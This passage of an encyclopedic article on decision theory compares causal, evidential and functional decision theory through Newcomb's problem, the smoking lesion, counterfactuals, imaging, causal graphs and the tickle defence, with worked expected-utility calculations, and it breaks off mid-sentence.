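# Must an agent's influence be causal? Causal, evidential and logical dependence in decision theory

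## Newcomb's problem and the two ways to value an option

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and wants. In most versions, the agent compares what would come of each act, which requires separating the facts that depend on the choice from those to hold fixed while choosing. This is usually easy. For example, taking an umbrella affects whether a walker gets wet but not whether it rains. Since 1969, philosophers have argued about harder cases, where the right choice depends on which facts an agent may treat as dependent on her act. Some count only the facts that her act influences causally. Others also count facts for which her act is evidence, or facts that follow logically from the way she decides.

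### Options, credences and expected utility

An agent's options are the acts open to her. Her credence in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1, and the utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much she wants it. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable the outcome is if she takes the option. The standard advice is to take the option with the highest expected utility.

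The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example of how this can go wrong. A student deciding whether to study for an exam reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and also if he is going to fail, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat whether he passes as fixed, when it depends on whether he studies. To use invented numbers, suppose passing adds 100 units of utility, studying subtracts 10, and his chance of passing is 0.9 if he studies and 0.4 if he does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, and not studying has 0.4 × 100 = 40.

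The phrase "his chance of passing if he studies" hides an ambiguity, and the whole dispute grows out of it. One reading is the conditional credence Cr(pass | study), the credence in passing that he would have on learning that he had studied. This number measures evidence, whatever the source of the evidence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads again, though one toss has no influence on the next. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses conditional credences all the same. It values an option A by

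V(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) × u(A and S),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world S, and u is the utility of doing A in that state.

Causal decision theory (CDT) keeps the agent's beliefs about what her act can influence apart from what the act would tell her. In the version that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981, the states are dependency hypotheses. Each of these spells out in full which of the things that matter to the agent her act would influence causally, and in what way, and which it would leave untouched. The formula is

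U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × u(A and K),

where K runs over the dependency hypotheses. The credence in K carries no condition "given A". For the student there might be three hypotheses: he passes whatever he does (credence 0.4), he passes only if he studies (0.5), and he fails whatever he does (0.1). Studying comes out at 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 again, and not studying at 40. What exactly "causally" means in the definition is a hard question in its own right, but here it makes no difference. Studying is evidence of passing because it helps to bring passing about, so the two formulas agree, as they do in most everyday decisions.

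### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised a case in which the two ways to value an option favor different choices. Robert Nozick, a philosopher at Harvard, published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record studied her and put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, but left it empty if it forecast that she would take both. The agent knows all this, and nobody can now change what the boxes contain. In Nozick's version, the predictor also leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to choose by a random method such as a coin toss. Most later versions, including the one in *What Nozick Did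 for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008), make the $1,000 box transparent.

| | The opaque box is full | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who take one box and people who take two, and let utility go by dollars. EDT weights each cell of the table by its probability given the act:

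V(one box) = 1,000,000R

V(two boxes) = 1,000,000(1 − R) + 1,000

The first exceeds the second when 2,000,000R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005, so the predictor need be only very slightly better than a coin toss. At R = 0.9 the values are $900,000 and $101,000, and at R = 0.99 they are $990,000 and $11,000. The threshold is low because one prize is much larger than the other. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) points out that it would be 0.55 if the prizes were $1,000,000 and $100,000.

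For CDT only two dependency hypotheses matter: the opaque box is full whatever she does, or it is empty whatever she does. Call her credence in the first p. Then

U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(two boxes) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

and taking both boxes is better by exactly $1,000 for every value of p. R does not appear. An agent who thinks the predictor nearly infallible and an agent who thinks it a fraud get the same advice.

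The same conclusion follows from dominance, without probabilities. One option dominates another if it does better in every state of the world. In each column of the table, the lower row pays $1,000 more, so two-boxing dominates. Nozick returned to the problem as a guest in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). He imagined that the opaque box has a transparent back and that someone has been looking into it for a week. Whatever this onlooker sees, she knows that the agent will leave with $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The agent lacks the onlooker's information, but it is hard to see why that should change the agent's choice.

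But the student with the exam also used a dominance argument, and his was a bad one. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner thought that the two-boxer makes the same mistake. They said that dominance is a safe guide only where the probabilities of the states are the same whichever act one performs, and here the probability that the box is full changes a great deal with the act. A second way of dividing up the possibilities supports their point. If the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", their probabilities do stay the same whatever the agent does. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 if the predictor is right and nothing if it is wrong, while two-boxing pays $1,000 and $1,001,000. Each option pays more in one of the two states, so neither dominates. Only the description of the states has changed, not the payoffs, so dominance reasoning needs some rule for choosing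 the states. The two-boxer uses states that the act does not influence, and the one-boxer uses states for which the act is no evidence. The two rules give the same answer for the student, since studying both influences whether he passes and is evidence of it.

William Bamberger, an economist among the letter writers, instead faulted the one-boxer. He wrote that she compares the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, when she ought to compare the two payoffs open to her. This describes the disagreement well, since a one-boxer and a two-boxer can agree on every frequency in the story and still choose differently. But it doesn't settle the disagreement, because a defender of EDT will answer that the agent has no better guide to her own payoffs than the winnings of people who choose as she does.

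R in EDT's formula must be the agent's own credence, given everything she knows, that the prediction matches her choice, so EDT does not simply tell her to copy whichever group ends up richer. Neal illustrates this with a quiz-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which the predictor is right 99% of the time. The predictor asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and the contestant says yes. The contestant also knows that philosophy graduate students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before deciding that her opaque box is empty. For her, taking one box is no longer evidence of a million, and EDT, like CDT, tells her to take both. In a true Newcomb problem, the agent must know how good the predictor is and have no private information that reveals the prediction.

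### How opinion divides

Nozick reported that "to almost everyone, it is perfectly clear and obvious what should be done", but that people split almost evenly on what that was. Benford (2010), a collaborator of Newcomb's who quotes the remark, recalls that Newcomb would have taken only one box because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being. Of the first 148 readers who sent attempted solutions to the *Scientific American* column, 89 chose one box and 37 chose both. The others proposed ways to cheat or said that such a situation or such a predictor could not exist.

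Philosophers lean the other way, though not by much. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, the most recent large survey of the profession, 39.0% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards one, and about 30% gave some other answer (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). The respondents were self-selected, and only 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed the survey. Of those, 1,071 answered this question, while 714 skipped it or did not know the problem well enough (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). Decision theorists were much less divided, with 73% of the 48 who answered favouring two boxes and 21% one. That may be because they know the arguments, or because of who goes into the field.

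Intuitions also seem to follow neither formula closely. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. EDT still favours one-boxing at that accuracy, with an expected $600,000 against $401,000. Neal, a two-boxer himself, thinks Nozick was wrong and that many people would still take one box. If Nozick was right, though, people are drawn to one-boxing by something like near-certainty about the million, and someone who is drawn to it only when the predictor is 99% accurate has not yet accepted EDT.

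### The smoking lesion

EDT does well in Newcomb's problem, where the people who follow it tend to leave with a million dollars. The usual argument against it is a medical case with the same structure. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with numbers and credits the case to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. An agent must decide whether to smoke in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. Smokers there get cancer more often because of a lesion that makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Among people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion and can do nothing about it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

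CDT gives the same answer as before, for the same reason. Her act does not influence her chance p of escaping cancer. Refraining is worth 1,000,000p and smoking is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so she should smoke.

Under EDT, she values each option by the evidence it would give her about whether she has the lesion. The story doesn't specify her credences, so suppose that her credence in having the lesion would be 0.8 on learning that she smokes and 0.2 on learning that she refrains. Her chance of escaping cancer is then 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.206 if she smokes, and 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.794 if she refrains. So V(smoke) is $207,000 and V(refrain) is $794,000, and EDT recommends that she give up a harmless pleasure. With these prizes, EDT would recommend this even if the first credence exceeded the second by just over a tenth of a percentage point.

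Most writers find the evidential advice absurd here, including many who are tempted to take only one box in Newcomb's problem. Nozick used a forerunner of the case in 1969 and repeated it in Gardner. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also brings a tendency towards the scholarly life. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because an academic career would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since who his father was is already settled. He concluded from the case that dominance reasoning can hold even when acts and states are correlated, and that what matters is whether the act influences the state. Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence. Roughly, the agent's craving for a cigarette already gives her whatever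 evidence smoking would, so the act adds none.

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that anyone who smokes in the second problem must, to be consistent, take both boxes in the first. In both problems, something outside the agent's influence settles whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to add a sure thousand. Nozick was also a two-boxer, but he was more careful about this argument. He warned that whatever makes one case hard and the other easy may also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who relies on the parallel needs to explain why Newcomb's problem seems so much less clear.

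Yudkowsky and Soares think Newcomb's problem differs importantly from the smoking lesion problem because the predictor works from a model of how the agent reasons, while the lesion contains no such model. Under their proposal, functional decision theory (FDT), the agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision function everywhere it is computed. This adds logical dependence to the kinds of dependence that may count in a decision. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the world must both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither influences the other. An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem.

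Causal decision theory has its own difficulty, which neither case shows. If determinism is true, a past state of the world and the laws of nature together determine everything that happens later. An agent could then have acted otherwise only if that past state or those laws had been different, but these are the facts that a causal theorist most wants to hold fixed.

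## What "causal" means in causal decision theory

How far determinism threatens causal decision theory depends on what its defenders mean by influence. The philosophers who built the theory between the 1970s and the 1990s explained influence differently and gave different formulas for the value of an option. All the formulas favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem, but some require stronger assumptions than others about what would happen if the agent acted otherwise.

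### From counterfactuals to causal graphs

The earliest version appears in a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972. Stalnaker had already proposed that "if A were the case, S would be the case" is true when S holds in the nearest possible world where A holds. He now suggested that an agent should weight outcomes by her credences in conditionals of this kind, in place of conditional credences. Gibbard and Harper developed the idea in 1978. Their formula is

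U(A) = Σ Cr(A □→ O) × u(O),

where O runs over the possible outcomes and A □→ O abbreviates "if I did A, O would result". They read the conditional as a causal counterfactual, which supposes a different act but holds fixed everything that the act does not influence. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's credence that the opaque box would be full if she took only that box is then just her credence that it is full. The same goes for taking both, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead.

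The formula works only if there is always a fact about which outcome an option would have. Gallow illustrates this in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* with a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Anyone who takes it loses $99 or $100. But someone might think that, before the toss, it is neither true that the coin would land heads if she took the bet nor true that it would land tails. Her credence in each conditional is then zero, so the sum is zero and the bet looks no worse than declining it.

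Lewis's dependency hypotheses avoid the problem because they can specify chances. In his fuller account, a dependency hypothesis is a conjunction of counterfactuals that state, for each option, what the objective chances would be if the agent took it. There can be a fact about the chance of heads even if there is none about how the coin would land, so the bet is worth −$99.50. Lewis holds the true dependency hypothesis fixed across the agent's options, though the outcome may vary with the option taken.

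Brian Skyrms arrived at a similar formula by another route, since he thought ordinary counterfactuals too ambiguous to build on. He separated the factors that the agent cannot influence from those that she can. If K is a full specification of the factors outside her influence and C is a specification of factors within it, his formula is

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × [Σ Cr(C | K and A) × u(C and K and A)],

with the outer sum over the Ks and the inner sum over the Cs. So conditional credences do have a place in CDT. Skyrms uses them for whatever the act can influence, and never lets the act count as evidence about K. In the smoking lesion problem, K includes whether the agent has the lesion.

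Howard Sobel and James Joyce assumed even less. According to Joyce, the facts do not determine any particular chance that a child you never had would have grown up to be a dentist. He and Sobel therefore used a procedure called imaging. For each possible world, the agent considers how things might have gone there if she had done A, and moves her credence in that world to the worlds where things go that way. When she conditions on A, she instead discards the worlds where A is false and scales up her credence in the rest.

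Newcomb's problem shows the contrast. Suppose an agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and believes the predictor is right 90% of the time.

| Possible world | Credence now | After conditioning on one box | After imaging on one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, opaque box full | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| One box, opaque box empty | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Both boxes, opaque box full | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
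| Both boxes, opaque box empty | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Imaging on one-boxing keeps the contents of the box as they are in each world, so the 0.05 in the third row moves to the first and the 0.45 in the fourth moves to the second. Imaging on either act gives a probability of 0.5 that the opaque box is full, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. EDT instead conditions on one-boxing, which gives a probability of 0.90 that the box is full.

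The interventionist version of CDT, which goes back to Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour in 1994, replaces counterfactuals with causal graphs. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains how it works. An arrow in the graph runs from each variable to those it directly influences. If C influences A and A influences B, the probabilities factor as

P(C, A, B) = P(C) × P(A | C) × P(B | A).

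An intervention sets A to a value a from outside and deletes the arrow from C to A. This removes the term P(A | C) and leaves P(C) × P(B | a). The probability of C doesn't change, and the probability of B becomes P(B | a).

In the smoking lesion problem, arrows run from the lesion to smoking and from the lesion to cancer, but not from smoking to cancer. An intervention on smoking deletes the arrow from the lesion to smoking, so the act is no longer evidence about the lesion. If the agent's credence in having the lesion is 0.5, her chance of escaping cancer is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.5 whether she intervenes to smoke or to refrain. EDT's figures were 0.206 for smoking and 0.794 for refraining. FDT also uses interventions, but Yudkowsky and Soares apply them to the output of the agent's decision function.

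Gallow proves conditions under which the counterfactual versions agree. If there is always a fact about which outcome each option would have, the formulas of Stalnaker, Lewis, Sobel and Joyce all give the same values, provided that an outcome includes the act and settles everything the agent cares about. If there are facts only about the chances, Stalnaker's formula can fail, but those of Lewis, Skyrms, Sobel and Joyce still agree if the agent sets her credences by the chances and has no special information about the future, such as a report from a reliable crystal ball. If even the chances are indeterminate, only imaging still applies. Vassend reports that most philosophers regard all the versions of CDT as equivalent, though Judea Pearl, who did much to develop the causal graphs, is less sure.

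### Causing an outcome and influencing it

These formulas rely so heavily on counterfactuals that one may wonder why the theory is called causal. Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, thinks it should not be. He holds that an agent should evaluate an act by the outcomes that would be likely if she performed it, and that this view is a rival to CDT and a better theory. His argument is that an act can cause a good outcome that does not depend counterfactually on it.

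In one of his examples, an agent wants a window broken and does not care how. Someone else has just thrown a stone that will break it. If the agent throws her own stone, it will knock the other one aside and break the window instead. Throwing takes some effort, and the window will break whatever she does.

If she throws, her throw will cause the window to break. This is token causation, the relation between one particular event and another that it brought about. An agent who wanted to cause good results in this sense would have a reason to throw. But the window would break whichever option she took, so a counterfactual theory correctly implies that she has no reason to throw.

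Hedden accepts that every existing version of CDT also tells her not to throw. He objects that they reach this answer by abandoning the idea that is supposed to guide them, that one should judge acts by how likely they are to cause good results.

Gallow answers that CDT has always been guided by a different causal thought. On this view, an agent should care only about what she may be in a position to influence. Token causation relates events, as in "the throw caused the breaking". Causal influence relates how or whether one thing happens to how or whether another does, as in "whether we catch the bus influences when we arrive". If the agent throws, it is fair to blame her for the broken window and ask her to pay for it, because responsibility follows token causation. But whether she throws does not influence whether the window breaks, so the breaking is outside her control. Christopher Hitchcock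 had argued in 2013 that CDT needs only influence, so the cases that make token causation hard to analyse do not undermine it.

The historical record mostly supports them. Lewis's own definition of causal dependence is close to influence: one event depends causally on another, distinct event if its chance would be higher with that event than without it. He and Skyrms usually wrote about what the agent can influence or control, but both sometimes slipped into the language of causation. Lewis's 1981 article opens with acts that "tend to cause good results", and Skyrms began a paper by recommending that agents evaluate acts by their "causal consequences". Gallow's explanation is that philosophers at the time had not yet carefully separated causation from influence. The founders also had a reason to prefer the broader name, since they wanted to include people who agreed that only influence matters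 but did not analyse influence through counterfactuals.

So the window case does not change what any version of CDT recommends, and the dispute about it is largely over the name. But the case does refute the popular summary of CDT, that one should do whatever tends to cause the best results. Céspedes starts from that summary in *Overdetermination in Inuitive Causal Decision Theory* and concludes that no version of the theory uses the most intuitive concept of causation. This is compatible with Gallow's conclusion, because applying the more intuitive concept leads to bad advice about the window.

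In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Dorst (2013) argues that Gibbard and Harper's counterfactuals sometimes fail to track the causal relations that matter to a decision. If he is right, Hedden should have kept the causal relations rather than the counterfactuals.

Hedden's other argument concerns acts that people value for their own sake. Before dinner, an agent can go for a walk or sit at home. She cares only about whether she walks and whether dessert is cake or jello. Dinner is already made, so walking makes no difference to the dessert. She should obviously walk. But her walk does not cause her to go for a walk, because they are the same event, and Hedden infers that CDT does not count the value she places on walking. A counterfactual theory does count it, because whether she walks trivially depends on whether she walks.

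Gallow replies by doing the calculation with Lewis's formula. Let walking and cake be worth 2 each, so that the four possible outcomes are worth 4 (a walk and cake), 2 (a walk and jello), 2 (sitting and cake) and 0 (sitting and jello). The dependency hypotheses are that there will be cake whatever she does and that there will be jello whatever she does. With a credence of 0.5 in each,

U(walk) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3

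U(sit) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

The hypotheses are only about dessert, but the formula assigns a utility to each combination of act and hypothesis. The pleasure of walking is therefore included in both terms of the first sum.

Hedden also worries that a dependency hypothesis might include which act the agent performs, since that does not depend causally on the act. A hypothesis that includes "she walks" would contradict the option of sitting, and the formula would then give no value for that option. Gallow thinks this mixes up two definitions. Lewis's hypotheses describe how other things depend on the act, and he required each to be compatible with every option. Skyrms's hypotheses describe factors outside the agent's influence, which do not include her own choice. Gallow seems clearly right about this, so the walking example gives no reason to abandon CDT. Hedden's remaining case, a bet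 about the past and the laws in a deterministic world, is harder to answer. McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, considers determinism a problem for any version of CDT built on the standard theory of counterfactuals.

### Two readings of "if I had taken one box"

Everything so far assumes the causal reading of counterfactuals, and there is another. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and that an agent has just taken both boxes and left with $1,000. Gallow points out that each of these remarks can sound true:

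- If she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and she would have got $1,000,000.
- If she had taken one box, the opaque box would still have been empty, and she would have got nothing.

The remark about the million is a backtracking counterfactual, in which the speaker supposes a different act and infers what must have come before it. The remark about the empty box is a causal counterfactual, because the speaker supposes a different act but holds the earlier prediction fixed.

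Both readings are ordinary English. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) gives an example from Frank Jackson. A man tells a woman that she would die if she jumped. She replies that she has no death wish, so if she jumped, there would be a safety net and she would live. Neither seems to have said anything false, though he holds fixed that there is no net and she holds fixed that she does not want to die.

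The meaning of the words therefore cannot decide Newcomb's problem, and each side needs a reason for deliberating with its own reading. *Two-boxing is irrational*, which defends one-boxing, makes a similar concession. To keep the causal reading, Gibbard and Harper must deny that "if I took one box, the predictor would have predicted it" and "if I took both, the predictor would have predicted it" are both true, even if the predictor never errs. That denial is doubtful as a description of English, but they are free to stipulate what their conditional means. They still need to defend their claim that a rational agent uses this conditional to decide.

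*Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (Horgan 1981) is the usual reference for letting the backtracking reading guide the choice. The case for doing so uses the four worlds in the table above. An agent who reasons with causal counterfactuals compares worlds in which the box has the same contents. The predictor is wrong in one world of each such pair, and she is nearly sure that world is not actual. On the backtracking reading, she compares the two worlds in which the predictor is right, which have almost all of her credence. She gets a million dollars in one and a thousand in the other. She wants money in the actual world, so it seems sensible to compare worlds that have a good chance of being actual.

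Causalists reply that a world can be probable without being available to the agent. If the box is empty, she cannot reach the world with the million by taking one box, however likely that world seemed beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causalists hold this view even when the prediction is certain to be correct. An agent who takes one box is then sure of $1,000,000 but would still have done better by taking both.

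The jumper helps their case. Her backtracking remark may be true, but it would be a terrible guide to action if she were on a ledge with no net below. A one-boxer can fairly answer that the jumper would see that there is no net. Her credence in a net, given that she jumps, would be close to zero, whereas the Newcomb agent cannot see into the box and the prediction remains strongly correlated with her act. But this answer rests on a conditional credence. The agent must already consult the evidence her act provides to know when backtracking is a safe guide, so the argument is little more than EDT stated in counterfactuals. It also shares EDT's problem with the smoking lesion, where a backtracking agent can tell herself that if she refrained, she would probably not have had the lesion.

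John Martin Fischer denied that the choice of reading matters so much, arguing that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still rely on dominance. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, replied that the argument is ingenious but fails. If the prediction depends counterfactually on the choice, in the sense that matters for deliberation, it seems rational to take one box.

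*Two-boxing is irrational* argues against the causal reading by examining what a two-boxer is trying to achieve. She expects to get $1,000, and she believes that she will get more than that if she takes one box. So her aim can only be to get more than she would get if she took one box. The paper's principle is that an aim stated with a "would" justifies an act only if it leads to an aim that can be stated without one. For example, suppose a businessman wants to make more than his rival would have made in his place. He believes that the rival would have made $1,000,000, so he acquires the plain aim of making more than $1,000,000, which gives him a reason to turn down an easy deal worth $900,000. Once the two-boxer has decided, she believes that the opaque box is empty, so her plain aim is to get more than nothing. But she also believes that she will get more than nothing if she takes one box,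 so this aim gives her no reason to take both.

A two-boxer has to reject the principle, and she can reasonably do so. In the argument, what she could achieve by taking one box depends on what she believes will happen if she takes it. She would express that belief as an indicative conditional, and Lewis had already said that indicative conditionals persuade one-boxers while counterfactual ones persuade two-boxers. Requiring every aim to pass an indicative test therefore assumes the one-boxer's view of what an act can achieve.

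### The case for counting only influence

Lewis objected that EDT recommends "managing the news". In the smoking lesion problem, refraining from smoking does not affect the agent's health. She wants to be healthy, not merely to have signs of health, so if she refrains, she gives up $1,000 for nothing. In Newcomb's problem, the causalist says, the one-boxer gives up $1,000 for good news about a box that someone else filled or left empty.

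The complaint is persuasive about the lesion but has less force against the one-boxer, who will say that she wants the million itself and expects to get it. Calling that mere news assumes that the contents of the box do not depend on her act in any way that matters.

Causalists must also be careful about when the agent evaluates her options. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, discusses a result that shows why. Before the agent in the table chooses, her credence that the opaque box would be full if she took only that box is 0.5. Suppose she then learns that she has taken only that box. In every world where she does so, the counterfactual is true exactly when the box is full, so her credence in it rises to 0.9, the number EDT uses. If she valued each option by the credences she would have after taking it, she would choose as EDT recommends. Anyone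 who wants her to ignore the evidence her choice provides must therefore explain why she should use her earlier credences.

Newer arguments for CDT appeal to actual value or the value of information rather than to intuitions about news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result by Andrew Bacon (2022) that only CDT maximises the expectation of an act's actual value, and one by Nielsen (2024) that only CDT respects the value of information. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the causal dominance principle behind the usual argument for two-boxing because they think it has counterexamples. They still defend taking both boxes, because they think rational choice should aim at actual value.

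Vassend's argument, published in the journal *Ergo*, has nothing to do with predictors or lesions. A computer works well most of the time but sometimes freezes. Its owner knows nothing about repairs, and there is no repair shop nearby. She should leave it alone, and the reasoning seems simple:

- Leaving it alone will not change the probability that it works.
- Meddling with it will lower that probability.

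Vassend argues that CDT can accept both claims and that EDT cannot.

He models the situation with three variables. A hidden part U influences a visible part X, and the system works exactly when the two are in matching positions. Suppose that U is equally likely to be in either of two positions and that X matches it 90% of the time. Left alone, the system works with probability 0.9. Forcing X into a chosen position cuts the link from U to X, so the parts then match only half the time. In the interventionist version of CDT, leaving the system alone is the act that changes nothing in the graph, so the system still works with probability 0.9 and both claims are true.

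EDT uses a single set of credences, so the owner's overall credence that the system will work must be an average of her credences given each act, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to perform it. If her credence is 0.9 given that she leaves the system alone and 0.5 given that she meddles, the average is below 0.9. Leaving it alone then raises the probability above her overall credence, which contradicts the claim that doing nothing changes nothing. Conditioning on a common cause does not help, because the example has none. The contradiction disappears if she is certain that she will leave the system alone, a possibility that Vassend's proof overlooks, but someone certain of that is hardly still deliberating.

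A defender of EDT can give up the claim about leaving the system alone and still reach the right decision, since 0.9 is more than 0.5. Vassend thinks giving up the claim has a drawback. If a computer malfunctions once every three weeks on average, its owner should be able to conclude from that record alone that the chance of a trouble-free week is about two-thirds. Under EDT, her credence also depends on how likely she thinks she is to meddle with it.

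This drawback seems small. If there is a 20% chance that she will meddle with the system, her forecast that it will work should be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, because she is one of the things that might break it. The past record shows how the system behaves when nobody interferes, so she can use it to set her credence that the system will work given that she leaves it alone.

Vassend's stronger reply is that the agent needs causal knowledge to use the record in this way. If EDT may take conditional credences from any source, a defender could also set the credence in cancer given smoking equal to the credence in cancer given an intervention to smoke, and EDT would no longer differ from CDT. Vassend is right that EDT needs some restriction on where its credences come from. But a defender can let causal knowledge inform those credences without accepting that only influence matters. In Newcomb's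 problem, the agent knows the whole causal structure, and her act is still excellent evidence about what is in the box.

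## Acting on evidence without causal influence

Evidential decision theory values an option by what the agent would learn from taking it, so it needs no account of influence. Richard Jeffrey set out the theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), four years before Nozick published Newcomb's problem.

### Jeffrey's theory

Jeffrey treated acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions. His agent has a credence in every proposition, including propositions about what she will do. Each proposition also has a desirability, which measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. If X and Y cannot both be true, then

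V(X or Y) = [Cr(X) × V(X) + Cr(Y) × V(Y)] / [Cr(X) + Cr(Y)].

For example, suppose a raffle ticket has a 1% chance of winning $1,000 and a 4% chance of winning $100. The news that it has won one of these prizes is worth (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.04 × 100) / 0.05 = $280. An act can also come true in several ways, one for each state of the world, and applying the rule to them gives EDT's usual formula, which weights each outcome by Cr(S | A).

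Under Jeffrey's theory, an option's value does not depend on how the agent divides up the states. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, one-boxing is still worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000 if the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". CDT's formula does depend on the division, because its credences are unconditional. With those states, it would make one-boxing worth $799,000 more than two-boxing instead of $1,000 less. A causal theorist therefore has to specify which states the agent may use, and needs the notion of influence to do so.

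Defenders of EDT count this as a virtue. They can stay out of disputes about counterfactuals, chances and causal graphs, and someone who doubts that fundamental physics contains any causes can still use the theory.

Jeffrey anticipated the complaint that his agent manages the news. He saw no difference between preferring one act to another as news and preferring it as an act, since the agent chooses which act to perform and so "makes the news". James Joyce replied in 1999 that there is a difference, and called an act's value as news its auspiciousness and its value as a means its efficacy. A two-boxer can wish to learn that she refused the extra thousand, because people who refuse it are usually rich, and still be right to take it. Joyce thinks people feel torn about Newcomb's problem because these two values conflict.

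### Whether causal beliefs add anything

Arif Ahmed defends EDT at length in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He allows that causal beliefs are useful. If a patient believes that a drug cures her infection, she has good reason to expect to recover given that she takes it. But Ahmed holds that once an agent has a credence in each outcome given each option, her causal beliefs should make no further difference to her choice.

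To refute this, a causalist needs an example of two agents with the same utilities and conditional credences who ought to choose differently because one thinks the act would cause the outcome and the other thinks the two merely share a cause. Ahmed responds to the possible examples one by one, drawing on medicine, economics and quantum mechanics as well as Newcomb's problem. In some cases, he argues, a realistic agent's conditional credences already favour the option that CDT recommends. In others, including certain bets in a deterministic world, the theories disagree and he thinks EDT gives the better advice. Some philosophers who reject EDT find part of this convincing. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment accepts that Newcomb cases support CDT and that some of Ahmed's examples support EDT, and concludes that decision theory needs a new account.

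Andy Egan's Psychopath Button (2007), which *Egan and Agents* discusses in detail, also seems to favour EDT. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them but would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. To add some numbers, let a world without psychopaths be worth 1 to him, his own death −10, and leaving things as they are 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, but it would be 0.95 if he learned that he had pressed. Then

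U(press) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45

V(press) = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−10) = −9.45.

CDT recommends pressing the button and EDT recommends not pressing it. Egan thought pressing was irrational, and *Egan and Agents* mentions informal polls in which philosophers without training in decision theory strongly agreed.

This is only weak support for acting on evidence where there is no influence. By pressing, Paul would learn that pressing causes his own death. Someone can think he should take that news into account and still think he should ignore news about things that pressing wouldn't affect. A causal theorist can also ask Paul to revise his credences as he deliberates. As he comes to expect that he will press, he should suspect that he is a psychopath, which lowers the expected utility that CDT itself assigns to pressing.

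The smoking lesion is a more direct threat to Ahmed's thesis. The agent's chance of escaping cancer is 0.206 given that she smokes and 0.794 given that she refrains. If smoking causes cancer, she should refrain. If a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, most people think she should smoke. So the two cases apparently have the same conditional credences but different right choices. Evidentialists reply that an agent in the lesion story would not have those credences.

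### The tickle defence

The figures 0.206 and 0.794 apply to an agent who knows nothing about herself except whether she smokes. But the lesion works by making people love smoking, and someone who loves smoking usually knows it. Suppose 1,600 people are distributed as follows.

| | With the lesion | Without the lesion | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craves a cigarette and smokes | 630 | 70 | 0.9 |
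| Craves a cigarette and refrains | 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Has no craving and smokes | 10 | 90 | 0.1 |
| Has no craving and refrains | 70 | 630 | 0.1 |

Of the 800 smokers, 640 have the lesion, and of the 800 people who refrain, 160 have it. These shares of 0.8 and 0.2 are the credences behind the original figures. But among the people who crave a cigarette, 90% have the lesion whether they smoke or not. An agent who notices her craving should therefore already have a credence of 0.9 that she has the lesion, and neither act would change it. Her chance of escaping cancer is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108 either way, so

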